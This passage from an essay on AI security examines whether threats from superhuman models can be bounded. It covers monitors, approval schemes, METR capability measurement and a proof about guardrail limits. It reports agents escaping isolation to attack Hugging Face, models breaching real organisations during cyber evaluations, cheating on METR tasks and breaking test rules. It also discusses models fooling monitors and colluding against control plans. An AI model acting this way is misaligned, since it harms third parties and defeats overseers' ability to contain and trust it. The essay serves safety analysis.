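The company can meet the last condition with a release program short enough to verify, and the third by suspending anyone whose request produces a change that looks like an attack. It could come closer to meeting the second by buying its monitor from a different developer and hiding the monitor's verdict from the approver until he has decided. But a capable enough model might still find one change that fools both the monitor and the approver. The company can plant bad changes to measure how often its checks fail together, but this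 only covers tricks its testers can think of, so the measure is useful only while the model can't think of better ones.

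## Whether a threat can be stated for an AI more capable than its designers

A guarantee against every attack in a set A doesn't cover an attack outside A. The company with the AI-written software can accept this gap when the attacker is an outsider of ordinary skill, because its engineers can imagine most of what such a person would try. If the attacker is the trained model, and the model is cleverer than the engineers, it may find attacks that they left out of A.

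Designers can also define A without listing attacks, by assuming a limit on what the attacker can do. Coral's assumption that nobody can make more than a trillion guesses covers every order in which an attacker might guess, including ones she hasn't thought of. The company could likewise define A as everything that a model of a certain ability could do from inside the sandbox. But then it needs an upper limit on the model's ability, and it has to work out what a model that able could do, which is hard if nobody at the company is that able.

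### Little brothers, governments and superintelligences

Arbital adapts a remark by Schneier into three grades of security. The first stops your little brother from reading your files, the second stops major governments from reading them, and the third stops superintelligences from getting what they want. Arbital calls the third "unobtainable" and adds that anyone who somehow achieved it would find it very hard to know they had.

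Even the second grade only makes an attack expensive. With tremendous effort, defenders can stop a government from reading a person's files over the internet, so that the government has to pay someone to break into the person's home. The defenders use methods that a whole profession has developed against human attackers. Arbital says these methods may fail against an attacker that is to the defenders as a human is to a mouse, because it may bypass whatever they have built. Like *AGI Ruin*, Arbital predicts that a superhuman attacker will be able to manipulate people. At the company, that would defeat the approver, who reads what the model writes.

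Arbital also blames the way people imagine attackers. They picture an AI on a disconnected server and then picture it giving up. Yudkowsky instead asked what he would do if he were trapped there and kept trying. According to Arbital, people who propose to control AIs by setting them against each other make the same mistake, because they seldom ask how the AIs might cooperate to defeat the plan.

The nearest thing to an exception is an AI that only reports whether mathematical statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory, and can send no more than 20 bits at fixed times. This channel allows only 2²⁰, or about a million, different messages, so designers can state the limit without knowing anything about the AI's ability. The AI might still be unsafe, according to Arbital, because the hardware might leak signals in some other way. It also couldn't write the company's software.

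This argument relies on analogy and doesn't prove that every defence would fail. But people miss attacks even when the attackers are only human, as Needham did for 17 years with a protocol he had helped to design. Arbital concludes that nobody should end up facing a superhuman adversary. Similarly, a security professional asked for an operating system that would stay unhackable for a century, with the fate of the world depending on it, should recommend a plan that doesn't depend on such a system.

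### A test for hidden guesses

Yudkowsky's preferred main defence, an AI that doesn't want to cause harm, is one way to follow that rule. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* uses the Omni Test, described earlier, to check whether a design follows the rule. To pass, the AI must remain aligned, or at least fail safely, even with unlimited knowledge and power.

The test exposes any step in a safety argument that relies on limits to what the AI knows or can do, without assuming that an AI will become omnipotent. Designers can't be very sure of such limits, so Arbital says safety shouldn't depend on them. The company would fail the test if it argued that its model is safe because it can't get out of the sandbox, when the model would attack other computers if it did get out.

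An AI can pass the test by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself, so it doesn't have to use unlimited power well. Guesses about its real abilities are still useful for choosing fallbacks, because fallbacks only have to stop an AI of realistic ability.

### Safe at any speed

Designers can use the same idea to deal with an unknown quantity, θ. Ordinarily, they would argue first that the system is safe if θ is below some limit, and second that θ is below that limit. If they can build a system that is safe for every value of θ, they don't need the second claim.

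In Yudkowsky's overnight example from MIRI's first dialogue, θ is the speed at which an AI improves itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI becomes dangerous after 10 units of improvement and that the programmers are away for eight hours. If they rely on pressing a pause button when they return, they are safe only if the AI improves by less than 1.25 units an hour. If the AI instead checks itself every second and suspends itself once it has improved by 2 units, they are safe at any speed up to 8 units a second, about 23,000 times as fast.

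That is a huge gain, but an AI that improved by 20 units in a millisecond could still pass the danger point between two checks. For speed not to matter, the system has to stop before each new ability takes effect. Yudkowsky's other example meets this condition by letting the AI use only methods that an operator has approved. A new method stays unused until the operator approves it, however suddenly the AI discovers it. A list of forbidden methods wouldn't give this protection, because it would omit any method nobody had thought of.

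Approval has its own weaknesses. Two methods may be harmless separately but dangerous together, like the pair of innocent-looking requests described earlier, and 100 approved methods form 4,950 pairs. The operator also has to understand each method well enough to judge it. If Arbital is right about how easily a superhuman AI could manipulate people, the system's safety depends on an operator whose judgment may fail. Yudkowsky admits the system might fail to work as intended because of some other mistake, but he would rather worry about that than about a system that hurts people even when it works as intended.

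One commenter on the omnipotence test thought it ambitious, and perhaps unnecessary, to ask that an AI system with many parts stay safe even if one part became omniscient while the others did not. The commenter didn't expect large gaps in ability to appear unnoticed, and thought designers could say fairly precisely how small a gap had to be. Someone replied that the system should then detect when one part gets too far ahead of another, and either limit that part or shut down. A third reader pointed out that the commenter had only called the scenario unlikely, and hadn't claimed the system would be safe if it happened.

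The two sides are closer than they sound, since both would have someone or something track how much cleverer the trained model is than its monitor. The company's monitor may be adequate as long as that gap is small. The dispute is then largely about whether anyone can measure the gap.

### What today's systems can't do

A threat can arguably still be stated, because current AI systems fail at many things. A developer can test each new model, state what that model might do, as safety cases are meant to, and revise the statement for the next one, so it doesn't need a threat model for every possible superintelligence.

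Some recent tests do find clear limits to what AI can do. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested AI systems on work in 11 valuable fields, including chip design and cybersecurity, and the best scored only 12%. All of them scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than popular forecasts suggest.

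A threat model needs an upper limit on ability, but a test result shows only what an AI did on one occasion. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind GDPx, says safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first if one leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where the filters were active. The scores may therefore understate what an attacker who gets past the filters could do with these models.

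Weakness in one kind of task does not imply weakness in attack. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has produced gains mainly in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that it is harder to apply where success is vague. The success of a break-in is easy to check, so a model could be very good at breaking into servers and still be poor at designing evaluations.

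### How far METR can measure

The best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve relating success to task length, and reads off the length at 50%.

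A task suite can measure a model's abilities only if it includes enough tasks that the model fails. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was then using. Understanding AI had reported in April that METR's interval for the length of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 could handle ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. A company that based its defences on the lower figure might be facing a model that can handle tasks 13 times as long.

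The method of analysis matters more as fewer tasks remain that are hard enough to test the models. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts to cheat, which were more frequent than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Scoring a cheat as a failure makes sense for measuring how well a model does honest work, but it could be misleading for a threat model, since finding holes in a test is close to what an attacker does.

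The 50% mark is also the wrong threshold for security, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. METR's data on GPT-5 help show what a 50% success rate means. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help it only with the mixed group. But a server's defender doesn't know which group a given method of attack falls into, and an attacker can choose among many methods.

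A tester would need about 300 independent tests without a single success to show, with 95% confidence, that a model succeeds at fewer than 1% of attacks. METR (2026) gives a similar number for the opposite problem. It says that measuring the length of task at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, and that a less varied set might miss the kind of task the model fails at in practice. By the same reasoning, a less varied set of attacks might miss the kind the model is good at.

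Actual assessments are much smaller. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten working days to test the model and used five tasks. It was studying whether the model would speed up AI research. It did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold or to assess the model's alignment.

METR has since extended its suite with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, as described in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This should raise the point at which the measurements become unreliable, although, according to the update's full title, the capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

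Extrapolating to the next model is risky too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

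### Whether the threat model can keep up

A developer who renews the threat model for each new system needs to finish before the system changes. METR recently spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as METR's original chart indicated, it grows by about 55% in that time. Even an ordinary measurement of one model takes METR at least one to two weeks. The AI in Yudkowsky's example would have to measure its own improvement in a second or less, so his way of avoiding the problem partly depends on solving it.

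According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the 11-week study estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold for extra precautions is when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, the company had said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the later study as suggesting that they had. The range is wide enough to allow either answer, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't examine it.

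The study also included three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. A threat model based on released systems would describe a weaker attacker than the models already working inside the company.

Nobody knows how long developers will have to catch up. Naam thinks real progress lags well behind the forecasts. Paul Christiano, who proposed security amplification, expects very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, as thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

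On present evidence, a developer can establish much of what a model can do, but can't put a firm upper bound on what the strongest models can do. This partial knowledge may be enough for a defence with a wide margin. A moderate error about the model's skill won't matter much if the company keeps AI-written changes on servers that hold no customer data, but it could be disastrous if the company relies on the model being too weak to write a change that fools the monitor.

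### What a proof about guardrails proves

A recent mathematical result seems to imply that no threat model can make a system secure if people talk to it in ordinary language. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. Gödel showed that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. NIST, the American standards institute where Vassilev works, announced that his proof shows no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt.

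Vassilev assumes an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some prompts, and there are infinitely many of them because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless words. A "checker" accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The theorem is that for every checker, there is a truth about forbidden prompts that it can never verify.

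The proof uses the following statement about a forbidden prompt *x*: every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.

1. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify it for at least one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and then outputs that prompt.
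3. This program contains a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes up only about log₂ *n* bits. If *n* is a million and the fixed part has, say, 50,000 bits, the program has about 50,020.
4. A program of 50,020 bits would then have output a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

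Vassilev's argument doesn't show that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. A filter that refuses every prompt, for example, blocks all the adversarial ones even though it can't prove the statement either. The program in the second step also needs some way to list the forbidden prompts. With unlimited time, a filter could go through the same list and eventually find any forbidden prompt an attacker sent, though it might keep innocent users waiting forever.

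Vassilev also proves a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle a filter could look each one up in a table. But there are so many that, as Vassilev points out, there aren't enough resources on Earth to test them all. This is a sound practical reason to expect gaps, and it doesn't depend on Gödel's results.

Vassilev means his result to apply to more than single guardrails. His checkers include cleaned training data, filters, approval steps and monitoring, which he treats together as a system's defence. But he considers only attacks that arrive as prompts, on systems with something they must not reveal or do, and not a model that attacks on its own initiative. He also doesn't show that a successful prompt must lead to a catastrophe. If the company's isolated servers really are isolated, a prompt that fools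 the model, the monitor and the approver still can't expose customer data.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves a related limit that is easier to interpret. If a fixed verifier never certifies a case that breaks the rules, some cases that obey the rules will be too complex for it to certify. A company that permitted only certified cases would therefore exclude some safe ones but admit none that break the rules. This would make its system less useful, as restricting a system to approved capabilities already does.

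Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the disputed step. He recommends that developers constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make each new attack too expensive for attackers, which is Arbital's second grade of security. This can deter human attackers, who have to fund their own attempts, but a model that can make thousands of attempts during training on its developer's computers doesn't bear that expense.

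### What the companies had assumed

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cyber evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Isolation was the first assumption to fail. A designer who relied on it could have stated the threat as one agent with one agent's abilities, which would have badly understated what OpenAI faced. The agents also did what Arbital says people forget to imagine, although they were far from superintelligent.

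OpenAI already had a warning from its models' misuse of an internal system. Continuing training was safe only if the models found no new security holes and OpenAI noticed any attack quickly. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. This was a failure of the overall design because isolation, containment and detection all failed in one episode.

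METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A threat model that included only outsiders and models trying to cause harm would have left out these agents.

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three of Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, some of them dating back to April. The design presumably assumed, whether or not anyone had written it down, that the models could reach only systems that belonged to the test. A configuration error in one part, the containment, made that assumption false. Nothing else prevented the breaches, so safety depended on the containment, and the design had no working fallback.

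Both companies were wrong mainly about their own systems, since it is obvious that a model might reach real computers during a cyber evaluation. The incidents are therefore little evidence about whether security against a superintelligence is possible, but they are strong evidence for Coral's harder half of the security mindset, guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions. They also weaken the case for relying on measured limits, because an accurate estimate of a model's ability doesn't help a company that is mistaken about what the model can reach. Developers can't count on models to follow the rules of a test either. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials in GDPx's alignment tests.

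Both evaluations would also have failed the omnipotence test, since each had an AI look for ways to break in and relied on barriers to keep the search harmless. But a developer can't measure how well a model breaks into computers without letting it try somewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted its external cyber evaluations that summer. The halt removed a source of danger but made it harder to find out what the company's next models could do.
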